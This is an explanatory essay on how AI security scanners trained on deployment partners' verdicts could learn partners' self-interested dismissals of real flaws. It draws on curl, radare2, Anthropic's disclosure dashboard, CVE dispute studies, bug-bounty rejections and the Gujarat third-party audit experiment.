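# Training AI on verdicts from partners with an interest in disputing its findings

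## What a partner's verdict is and why a partner might dispute a true finding

Companies increasingly use AI systems to search their own products for flaws, especially security vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code that an attacker could use. People at the company then judge whether each reported flaw is real. An AI developer can train on these verdicts so that later versions report more of the kinds of flaws that companies confirmed and fewer of the kinds they rejected. But a company may have an interest in rejecting a true finding, because calling a real flaw "not real" may save it money or spare it an awkward exchange with a regulator. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on verdicts from self-interested companies. Much of what we can say about what a model learns from such verdicts, and whether anyone can keep the companies honest, therefore has to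 be inferred from related evidence.

In an invented example, a firm that sells office routers runs an AI scanner over the router's code. The scanner reports that a specially built web request opens the administration page without a password, and rates the flaw as serious. An engineer looks at the report for ten minutes, reasons that people only use that page from inside the office, and marks the report "not real". But the flaw is real, because anyone on the office wifi can use it to take over the router. Some months later, the scanner's developer trains its next model on the verdicts of all its customers, and the router report is counted as a mistake in that data.

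The reported flaw is a *finding*. The router firm is a *deployment partner*, an organisation that uses the AI system on its own products or data and judges what the system reports. The engineer's mark is the partner's *verdict*.

### From a mark to a changed model

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In one common form of training, the model writes a report and receives a single number, the *reward*, that scores it. If a confirmed finding earns 1, a finding marked "not real" earns 0, and the model's reports earn 0.6 on average, the training software shifts the weights slightly to make reports like those above the average more probable and reports like those below it less probable. After many thousands of these steps, the model has moved toward the kinds of reports that earned higher rewards. The training uses only the reward, and nobody goes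 back to the router's code to check the verdicts.

The shift also extends beyond the router, because the same weights produce every report. Training against this report can make the model less likely to report password bypasses in other firms' products, flaws that an attacker can reach only from an internal network, or flaws it describes in the same style. Which of these it reports less often depends on what the rejected reports have in common.

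A partner's verdict can affect a model's later behaviour in four ways, only one of which changes the model's weights. That one has the widest effect, because every customer of the next model gets the result and nobody can easily trace it to particular verdicts.

A tool can store a partner's rejections as rules and hide any new finding that matches one. When a later scan by Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner for enterprise customers, reports a dismissed issue again, the software matches it to the earlier dismissal and keeps it closed, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. AuditAgent, an AI scanner for blockchain contracts, filters a little more broadly, removing "similar" findings from all future scans of the same code repository, according to Nethermind's *Finding Exclusions*. Each stored rule applies to only one partner, who can reverse it.

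A partner can also edit the model's context, the text it reads before it decides. Each Claude Security project has a threat model, a document that describes how the code runs, who can reach it and which risks the company has accepted. The AI model uses this to choose what to flag and how to rate each finding, and customers can rewrite the document. If the router firm adds that only trusted staff can reach the administration page, any finding that starts from that page may drop in severity or disappear, including future findings.

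Dismissals can also change what a tool reports through product decisions, even if no model learns from them. Suppose the scanner's developer tracks the share of findings that customers dismiss and wants to lower it. Its staff can raise the confidence a finding needs before the tool shows it, switch off an unpopular category, or ship whichever version of the model draws fewer dismissals. Every customer then sees fewer of the kinds of findings that were often dismissed, and examining the training runs wouldn't reveal the cause.

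### What the verdict menus record

Most tools let a partner close a finding in several ways. For Claude Security, Anthropic lists four grounds for dismissal: false positive, accepted risk, duplicate and other reasons. The user can attach a note. AuditAgent's choices are false positive, by design and not relevant. Snyk API & Web, a scanner for websites and the interfaces behind them, separates "Invalid" from "Accept risk", and Snyk's *Invalid findings and false positives* gives an example of the difference. The scanner correctly reports that a site permits a weak cipher because it uses its provider's default configuration of TLS 1.2, a version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The owner keeps the setting because it lets a broader range of people connect. Snyk asks such owners to choose "Accept risk", since "Invalid" means that the vulnerability does not exist. Software teams often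 call this decision to leave a real flaw unrepaired *won't fix*.

Of these verdicts, only "false positive" or "Invalid" clearly means that the model was wrong. "Duplicate" means that the flaw is real but someone else reported it first. "By design" is less clear, because the code does what the finding describes but the partner contends that it should. A developer who sorts all verdicts into confirmed and dismissed, and gives every dismissal a reward of 0, therefore penalizes a lot of correct work.

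On 5 November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, considered 36 "just bugs", found that three were not even bugs, and judged one completely wrong. So 11% of the reports identified vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a problem in the code. Giving the same negative label to every report that wasn't confirmed as a vulnerability would mark 40 as failures, even though 36 of them describe actual defects. Stenberg complained that the reports were of high quality but classified problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. Small bugs should therefore be rated as small bugs, because a reward of 0 teaches the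 model not to report them.

The verdict on a finding can change even when the code and the report don't. curl has been gradually raising its bar for what counts as even a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 in the batch might have passed under the old standard.

The choice of label also matters to the partner. "Accepted risk" records that the firm knew about the flaw and left it in place, while "false positive" does not. In Claude Security, either label closes the finding. A partner that doesn't intend to repair anything therefore has some reason to pick "false positive", the label that does the most harm in training. This incentive is inferred from how the menus work, which doesn't show how often partners act on it.

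### What a partner gains from "not real"

The most obvious reason for a partner to dispute a true finding is to avoid the work of fixing it. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that the models in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for selected organisations, found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching could not keep pace. curl's maintainers still had eleven of their November bugs waiting when Stenberg wrote. Many of the reports came with a proposed patch, but more often than not a person still had to read a long report and write the fix. In another post, Stenberg mentions people whose contracts require them to address scanner alerts within a set number of business days "or face consequences". If a dismissal counts as addressing the alert, answering "not real" is the easiest way to meet the deadline.

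Some tools directly reward users for dismissing findings. AuditAgent gives each scan a security score, and an excluded finding immediately stops counting toward it, whichever reason the user picks. Nethermind points out that excluding a false positive rated High can lift a scan out of "High risk" or "Moderate risk", and a "Review Findings" button appears under the result while the score is below 100. Correct exclusions make the score more accurate, but excluding a real flaw raises it in the same way. Nethermind limits the damage by warning against excluding too much and by listing every finding in the PDF report, so a client who asks for the PDF sees what the dashboard leaves out. Users can also click a thumbs-down button to call a finding wrong without hiding similar ones, but Nethermind describes that button as feedback only, so a user who wants a better score has to exclude the finding.

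Concerns about reputation, liability and legal duty all arise under the Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union regulation that covers connected hardware and software, including routers. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product, and any severe security incident, to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Once it becomes aware of the problem, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for incidents, within a month. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that the authorities usually keep notifications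 from the public and that reporting a flaw does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to fix it, though they expect growing pressure to do so.

The duties now in force give a partner little direct reason to dispute a scanner's finding. The duty to report a flaw begins only with reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* stresses that a vulnerability does not trigger this duty by itself, however serious it is. If the router firm confirms the password bypass today, it owes the authorities no report under the Act until it learns that someone has used the bypass in an attack.

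The rest of the Act, which is stricter, applies from 11 December 2027. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, products must then reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and disclose them once a fix is out. A firm that knows or has reason to believe that its product doesn't comply must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it. Models already on sale by that date are exempt from these requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Act makes collective actions on behalf of consumers possible. A confirmed finding is written proof that a flaw was "known" under the first requirement. That requirement covers only "exploitable" flaws, meaning those an adversary could use effectively "under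 practical operational conditions", so a firm can accept that a bug exists but dispute that it is exploitable.

The same law also gives firms a reason not to dispute true findings. "Reason to believe" covers more than what a firm has admitted, and after an attack, an authority would want to see any scanner report that the firm had marked "not real". Misleading an authority that asks for information carries a separate fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. The firm's own judgement also matters for the reporting deadlines. According to the summary of the Commission's guidance in Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an attack is under way. The official reporting platform does not record that moment, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026,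 the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so a firm has to prove it from its own records. The Act therefore probably increases both what a firm gains from a wrongful dispute that stays hidden and the penalty if the dispute is discovered. Whether it encourages or discourages such disputes overall depends on how likely discovery is.

### When the partner is right, and what the finder gains

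Many disputes are honest, and many of the honest ones are correct, because the partner knows things about its system that aren't in the code. Anthropic acknowledges that because Claude writes the threat model from the code, it can miss how the customer deploys the product and which patterns the company has accepted. Addleshaw Goddard gives the common case of a product that contains a vulnerable component but never runs the vulnerable part. In May 2026 curl's security team reviewed five vulnerabilities that a scan with Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, had labelled "confirmed". Stenberg writes that after several hours' work, the team still considered only one of them a vulnerability. Three of the others described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The one completely wrong finding in the November batch had the problem backwards,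 and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described, so a model trained on that rejection would learn something true.

Finders also have an interest in the outcome, because they benefit from high counts. The November batch arrived in an automated email announcing "45 security vulnerabilities in curl", nine times as many as the maintainers confirmed. A total like Glasswing's 10,000 is good publicity for whoever sells the model. Stenberg concluded from the May scan that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", while SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry read the same result as a sign of how robust curl is. The scan's one confirmed flaw, in heavily audited code, is consistent with both readings. A developer that distrusts its partners' verdicts and trusts its own model's count is still relying on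 an interested party.

Partners have a standing reason to be truthful because they run scanners to find flaws. The curl project joined OSS-Scanner voluntarily, and its maintainers put all 45 reports on GitHub, where anyone can read them and dispute the verdicts. But a firm that sells closed software to customers who read its security score may also have a reason to dispute a true finding.

### Slips, bias and misreporting

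The router engineer could have reached the wrong verdict in three ways. The first is random error, where the engineer meant to confirm the finding but clicked on the wrong row. Such errors affect good and bad findings of every type equally, so they mostly slow learning down without skewing it in a particular direction. The second is honest bias, where the engineer sincerely believes that nobody inside an office attacks a router, and so rejects every finding that depends on such an attacker. The third is strategic misreporting, where the engineer reproduces the attack but marks the finding "not real" because the product ships on Friday.

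Training software cannot always distinguish bias from misreporting. Both are *systematic errors*, meaning that they depend on the content of the finding, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. But they need different remedies. A working demonstration of the attack may persuade an engineer who sincerely doubts the finding, while an engineer who is misreporting already knows the finding is true and will change the verdict only if the incentives change. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because people more easily believe what suits their employer.

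The vocabulary for all this has a trap in it. In security documentation a "false positive" is a finding that is not real. Research on reward errors uses the same phrase for something else. There the thing that can err is the verifier, meaning whoever or whatever hands out the reward, and a false positive is a reward for a bad output. The router firm's records would thus list a "false positive" where a machine learning paper would count a false negative. Separate terms avoid the collision:

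| | Partner's verdict: real | Partner's verdict: not real |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is real | correct confirmation | *wrongful dispute* (the verifier's false negative) |
| The finding is a *false alarm* | *wrongful confirmation* (the verifier's false positive) | correct dispute |

The *wrongful-dispute rate*, w, is the share of real findings that a partner calls not real. It can differ greatly from the share of disputes that are wrong. If a partner with w = 0.1 disputes every false alarm, and a weak scanner produces 100 findings of which 20 are real, the partner wrongly disputes 2 and rightly disputes 80. About 2% of the "not real" verdicts are then wrong. With a strong scanner that produces 80 real findings in 100, the same partner wrongly disputes 8 and rightly disputes 20, so about 29% of the "not real" verdicts are wrong. As scanners improve, a "not real" verdict therefore becomes weaker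 evidence that the model made a mistake, even though the partner is no less honest.

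## How developers, model makers and outside firms judge the same reported flaws

Measuring a partner's wrongful-dispute rate requires knowing which findings are real from a source other than the partner. Public data almost never include that information, but they do include several records in which parties with different interests judged the same findings or findings from the same scanner. Some of these records are detailed enough to test why the verdicts differ.

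A developer that rates a finding as less severe than the reporting model did may be protecting itself. It may also have information about the code that the model lacked, or use a different threat model. The model may have overstated the severity. The gap may also come from selection, because only some findings get a second rating and those findings aren't typical.

### What "94.2% valid" means

The largest record is Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Six outside security firms that Anthropic engaged had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. The projects' maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

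The firms reproduce each issue and count it as valid if the bug is real. It still counts if someone else had already reported it, or if the maintainer probably won't fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model or affects code that attackers can't normally reach. The 94.2% is therefore the share of issues that the firms judged to be real bugs, before any maintainer had seen the reports. Anthropic warns that reviewers can err in either direction, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

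The 94.2% also does not describe what maintainers receive, because only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through an outside firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The headline figures do not include a count of reports that maintainers rejected. The closest figure is the 3,635 reports listed as "acknowledged by maintainer", which means only that someone replied.

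About 12% of the reported flaws have a patch, but this is only weak evidence that maintainers dispute the rest. On 22 May the share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures copied into a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The number of reports has more than tripled since then, so many of them are recent. Maintainers are also short of time. Anthropic wrote in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. An unpatched flaw may be in dispute, but it may just as well be waiting for a patch. A developer that treated missing patches as verdicts of "not real" would partly be training its model on how busy maintainers are.

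### Three ratings of severity

The dashboard records up to three severity ratings for each finding. Claude assigns one when it first analyses the flaw, an outside firm may assign another during review, and the maintainer may add a third. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in September. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

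Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so the company gains if buyers distrust a model's own ratings. But the comparison uses Anthropic's public ledger of findings, so others can check it.

Garrity's argument about withdrawn findings is weaker, because a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm. The ledger then listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the 91.4% share of valid findings that Anthropic was reporting at the time. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry can also be withdrawn because it duplicated a known issue or because someone edited its details, which creates a new entry. Garrity's point that the totals didn't match is stronger, since the dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger contained 202. Anthropic has since corrected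 some of its counts, and three totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of one another.

Selection affects the gap between the 91.5% and the 51.3% in two opposite ways. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, and a maintainer who decides that a bug isn't a vulnerability has no reason to publish one, so the sharpest disagreements may be missing. If they are, the true gap is larger than the reported one. But selection also makes the gap look larger than it is, because Anthropic gives priority to findings with high ratings. When people pick findings because one rater scored them high, a second rater will tend to score them lower, even if both raters are equally good.

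An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 200 real flaws, 100 are serious and 100 are moderate. Two raters each classify 80% of both kinds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each rater calls 100 of the 200 flaws serious, so neither is harsher. If only the 100 flaws that the first rater called serious are published, they consist of 80 serious flaws and 20 moderate ones. The second rater calls 64 of those 80 and 4 of those 20 serious. In the published record, the first rater therefore calls 100% of the flaws serious and the second calls 68% serious.

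The outside firms' verdicts help show how far maintainers downgraded findings because Claude exaggerated and how far because of self-interest. The firms have no product to protect, and they work for Anthropic, whose model made the findings. By May, they and in a few cases Anthropic itself had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and kept 1,094 of those, or 69%, at high or critical. Garrity's percentages imply that maintainers kept between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. If the two sets of findings were alike, a reviewer with no stake in the software would also have made well over half of the maintainers' downgrades. The sets aren't exactly alike, because one consists of everything the firms had assessed and the other of findings that maintainers had rated. But the firms' downgrades went against their client's interest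 in a high count, so they are fairly good evidence that Claude overrated severity.

In the November dashboard, however, Claude's severity ratings exactly match the firms' on 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 findings Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical. Where they disagreed, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. Claude may have become much better at rating severity after May, but the selection of findings may also explain the agreement. The table covers only findings in the disclosure ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to get there. The firms may also be influenced by Claude's rating if they can see it.

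If the firms' agreement with Claude is genuine, maintainers rate findings much lower than the firms do, and exaggeration by the model can't fully explain the gap. Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see during a scan. Comparing the firms' and maintainers' ratings of the same findings would isolate the part of the gap that appears only when the reviewer owns the code, but the dashboard's table doesn't include this comparison.

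### curl and radare2

In November 2026, two open-source projects published their experience with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's vulnerability-finding service. Anthropic had launched it in October because people could not review possible flaws as fast as models found them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Projects that join receive findings that no person has reviewed.

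curl confirmed 5 of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities. radare2, a free toolkit for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports, and its maintainer, who writes as pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, tested every one and found no false alarms. At first sight one project rejected 89% of its findings and the other rejected none.

Most of that difference disappears when both are asked the same question. pancake ran the demonstration attached to each report and checked that something was wrong. curl's maintainers also asked whether the fault counted as a vulnerability.

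| Who judged | Findings | Real problem in the code | Confirmed as a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms, many projects | 6,376 | 94% | no separate count |
| curl, November 2026 | 45 | 91% | 11% |
| radare2, November 2026 | 372 | 100% | no count yet |

The three rates for "real problem" are close, although the firms, curl and radare2 judged different findings. The large disagreement is over which bugs count as vulnerabilities. The scanner makes this distinction too, and sent curl 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs alongside the 45 it classed as vulnerabilities. It rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium, which the maintainers lowered to low. Stenberg reports that 80% of this batch turned out to be "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the other reports curl received in 2026. OSS Scanner thus seems unusually quick to call a bug a vulnerability, although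 part of the difference may come from curl's stricter standard.

Self-interest doesn't explain curl's verdicts especially well. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by the time Stenberg wrote, which it wouldn't have done if it wanted to look flawless. It also fixed most of the bugs it refused to call vulnerabilities, so it wasn't avoiding repairs. But calling a bug a vulnerability adds work even when the repair is the same. Someone has to assess the impact, trace which change introduced the flaw and write an advisory, work that pancake describes as "a project of its own". An overworked team has some reason to prefer "just a bug", and nothing in either post rules out that motive.

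Knowledge of the project is clearly one factor in these judgements, as in May, when Mythos reported three documented behaviours of curl as vulnerabilities. In radare2, the same lack of knowledge affected the proposed patches. pancake accepted all the findings but often had to rework the patches because they fixed only symptoms, overlooked design decisions or left similar bugs nearby.

The code differs too. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes Mythos's report on curl, which described the project as among the most heavily audited of its kind and predicted that few flaws would be found in its core. One person maintains most of radare2's more than one million lines as a hobby. pancake's employer allowed a couple of weeks for repairs, and about 200 of the flaws were fixed in four days. That made it easier to agree with the findings.

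Both projects also chose to join. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This comparison is therefore least likely to include maintainers who are overwhelmed by reports, who have the most to gain from quickly dismissing a flaw as not real.

### Disputes in the public catalogue

Developers and finders disagreed about flaws long before AI scanners, and some of those disagreements are recorded in the CVE list, the international catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. Several hundred organisations can issue these numbers, including many vendors that issue them for their own products. If a vendor doesn't issue one, the finder can go to an issuer of last resort, such as MITRE, the organisation that runs the programme.

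Public disputes are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counts 40,480 CVE records for 2025, of which 120 were tagged "disputed" and 85 were rejected after publication, together about 0.5%. The shares for 2023 and 2024 are similar. These figures don't show how often developers reject findings, because most rejections aren't public. Issuers dropped another 1,545 CVE numbers for 2025 before publishing anything, often for housekeeping reasons such as duplicates, and a report that a vendor dismisses may never get a number.

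Academics who report flaws have an interest of their own, because they use CVE numbers to show that their methods matter. In *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (USENIX Security 2025), Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues traced all 1,803 CVEs that 304 security papers claimed as their own discoveries between 2020 and 2024. For 34% of the CVEs, they either found no public confirmation or fix or found that maintainers disputed the claim. Most of these cases lacked information, with 274 records still sealed and 161 that said too little to trace the outcome. Another 101 concerned software that seemed to be abandoned, and maintainers had ignored 26. Maintainers openly disputed only 52, or 2.9% of all the CVEs.

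Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 99% of the 505 CVEs from ordinary issuers, which are mostly vendors numbering flaws in their own products, but only 65% of the 626 from MITRE. Vendors did not necessarily receive better reports, since they check each report before issuing a number and the ones they reject are not recorded. A partner could likewise appear to agree with nearly all of an AI's findings if the only surviving record were the list of those it accepted.

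In some cases of open opposition, the researchers clearly overclaimed. One paper counted three flaws that developers had closed as invalid well before the paper could have been submitted. Other disputes are about the threat model. In a paper that claimed 61 CVEs in connected devices, a vendor disputed three, saying it does not accept flaws that an attacker can use only after logging in. The router firm from the earlier example could adopt a similar policy for attackers inside the office. Such a policy might reflect a considered view of who attacks the product, or it might be a convenient way to dismiss a whole class of expensive flaws. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, and a model trained on them would learn to stop reporting that class.

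Schloegel and colleagues treated the maintainers' judgement as authoritative, but acknowledge that a maintainer may refuse a CVE to limit damage to the project's reputation. *A Systematic Analysis of Debated Vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database*, by Elder and Williams, examines CVEs from 2018 whose status as vulnerabilities someone had contested. Maintainers started 90% of the debates, all of them over products for which someone else issued the CVE numbers. The most common objection concerned the conditions an attack would need, such as the level of access, and the next most common concerned who was responsible for preventing it. In one case, a reporter claimed that code could escape from the sandbox of virtualenv, a Python tool, and several people replied that virtualenv had never been meant as a secure sandbox.

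In 53 debates the maintainers' plans were clear. They planned to change the code in 22 and to change nothing in 23. In the other 8 they planned to change the documentation or treated the report as a feature request. The maintainers who planned a code change accepted the work of a repair while rejecting the "vulnerability" label, so they weren't rejecting it to avoid that work. They may still have wanted to avoid a public record of a vulnerability. For anyone training on verdicts, a "not a vulnerability" followed by a code change is therefore weak evidence that the model reported nothing useful.

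### Do vendors understate severity?

Severity scores allow a test of self-interest on a much larger scale. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 CVEs scored by both the issuing body and the US National Vulnerability Database. The scoring standard combines eight judgements, such as how complex the attack is and whether a victim has to click on something, into a number from 0 to 10. If vendors understate severity to protect their products, their scores should be lower than those from issuers with no product at stake.

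Zhang and colleagues report that when an issuer's score conflicts with the database's, vendors tend to score about 1.2 points higher than the database and independent researchers about 1.1 points lower. This seems to misread the underlying regression. Those numbers compare vendors and researchers with a baseline issuer, whose own distance from the database is the regression's constant, about −1.5. Adding the constant puts vendors roughly 0.3 points below the database and researchers about 2.6 points below, before accounting for the regression's other factors. Vendors still rate flaws as more severe than researchers do, relative to the same database, so the data don't support the idea that vendors play everything down.

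The score comparisons don't clear vendors of playing down flaws either. A vendor that issues its own identification numbers decides which flaws receive one, so the flaws it most wants to play down may have no score to compare.

To find out why the scores disagreed, the researchers consulted the US database's staff, six issuers and seven other experts. In some cases, both scores were correct. For example, a Linux distributor may score a flaw lower because it ships its system with a protection turned on that the original software lacks. Other disagreements arose because the database's analysts had only a short public description and assumed the worst where details were missing. Inconsistent scoring also contributed. Microsoft had 291 groups of CVEs with identical descriptions, and its own scores differed within 207 of them. When the researchers also matched the type of weakness and the product,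 the scores still differed in 75 of 159 groups.

The share of issuers that typically differed from the database on at least one of the eight judgements fell from 48% in the period up to January 2025 to 16% between February 2025 and March 2026. This measure counts a missing database judgement as agreement. Descriptions also became longer over the same period. Vendors' interests presumably hadn't changed, so the improvement suggests that missing information had caused a good part of the disagreement.

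Zhang and colleagues also retrained an existing model that predicts severity from descriptions and tested it separately on each issuer's records. On Wordfence's records, its accuracy in judging whether a victim has to take part in the attack fell by about 40%. They warn that such models may be learning the "risk appetite" of whoever supplied the labels. A model trained on partners' verdicts could likewise learn the partners' risk appetite.

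### Why companies close reports as invalid

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, are closer to a deployment partner's situation. The company judges reports about its own product, and accepting one as valid may cost it money. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public reports from the platform HackerOne, including 1,400 that the companies had not accepted.

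Their list of reasons for rejecting reports of leaked information includes false alarms and problems that nobody could reproduce, but also flaws in someone else's software, assets outside the programme's scope, deliberate trade-offs between convenience and security, and findings that the company considered valid but too minor to act on. In one case the flaw was real but affected a website that the programme did not cover. A report marked "invalid" on such a platform therefore often describes a real flaw that the company won't pay for.

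The researchers also found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs the better outcome went to the reporter with the higher reputation score, and in 25% to the one with the lower score. This could reflect favouritism or better reports, since HackerOne raises a reporter's score when a company accepts a report, so people who write better reports will have higher scores. Some of the pairs also involve different companies. Palo Alto Software and Kubernetes, for example, could both be right in their verdicts on near-identical reports of a flaw that let an attacker trick users into clicking hidden buttons. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw, while Kubernetes turned down the report because its website had no sensitive action for anyone to trigger.

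Rejections seem to follow patterns that a model can detect. GPT-5 recognised 29% of the rejected reports about leaked information when given each report alone, and 86% when also given similar past reports with the reasons for any rejections. The experiment didn't train GPT-5, and the patterns may be sound. But the results suggest that reviewers' rejections are often predictable from a report's content, so any mistakes among them may well be systematic.

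### Telling the explanations apart

A distinctive sign of self-interest is that verdicts on the same flaw should change with the stakes. Many vendors build the same open-source components into their products, so one could compare their verdicts on a single flaw in a shared component, after checking that each product runs the affected code. One could also compare a firm's verdicts in the week before a release with those in the week after. Field experiments that change who pays the reviewer best isolate this effect, but none of the security records here comes from such an experiment.

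If the partner rejects a finding because it knows the system better, it should be able to name the fact that defeats the attack, and the attack should fail on the product as customers run it. An independent party could check this by trying to reproduce the attack. If a neutral reviewer with the same information also lowers the rating, the finder probably exaggerated. The firms' downgrades in May suggest that Claude did. Selection is the easiest explanation to test, because its effect should disappear if everyone rates a random sample of findings, including those that nobody plans to report.

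Developers who sincerely hold a different threat model should be able to show it before a scan begins. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), 75 project committees first wrote down which components they trust, which risks they leave to whoever runs the software and what they consider out of scope. The foundation's security team then checked each document against the code. Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, and the foundation says these models spared maintainers findings that fell outside them. It also reports few false alarms but gives no rates with and without the documents, so the size of their effect on false alarms is unknown. A committee that writes its exclusions in advance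 can't tailor them to an embarrassing finding, although it could still exclude a whole class of flaws it would rather not fix.

If a partner marks a finding "not real" and then quietly changes the lines of code it refers to, the verdict was probably wrong or misleading. Anyone can check for such changes in open-source projects.

Open-source maintainers are an imperfect stand-in for deployment partners because they don't pay for the scans, their code is public, and their verdicts increasingly are too. A company that pays for a scanner has more reason to want accurate findings, but it may also have sales, contracts and regulators to think about, and outsiders can't inspect the findings it rejects. Rates from curl or radare2 are therefore weak evidence about w for such a company, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low.

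Verdicts on closed code are mostly unpublished. About fifty organisations took part in the first month of Glasswing, and Anthropic's update only summarises their judgements. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, with a false-alarm rate that its team considers better than human testers'. The update doesn't include the rate, the findings Cloudflare rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

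## Field studies of reviewers paid by the party under review

In security records such as curl's, a reviewer's interest is hard to separate from the reviewer's knowledge of the product. Separating the two requires changing who pays or who judges while keeping the thing under review the same. Economists have found or created such changes in pollution control and bond rating, and the verdicts usually changed too. None of these studies involves AI or software flaws, so their relevance depends on how closely each arrangement resembles a deployment partner judging a finding.

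### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose a certified audit firm and paid it an agreed price. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. They sent their report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

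Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed a false report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

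### The four changes

The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to file these audits. About half, chosen by lottery, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and the plant had to accept the choice, so a reputation for leniency no longer brought in work. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small margin.

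Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these checks, but in 2009 they faced no stated penalty for a mismatch. In 2010 the researchers also began to pay auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

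Late in 2010 the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### How far the false reports fell

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. More plants were also very clean than the auditors had reported. A figure just under the limit took no effort to produce and drew little attention, so auditors seem to have used it as a default. Their errors were therefore systematic, like those of a partner who routinely answers "not exploitable" because nobody will question it.

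Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the repeat readings under the old system met the standard. The share among the auditors' readings was 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system cut this excess by 23.4 points, or about 80%.

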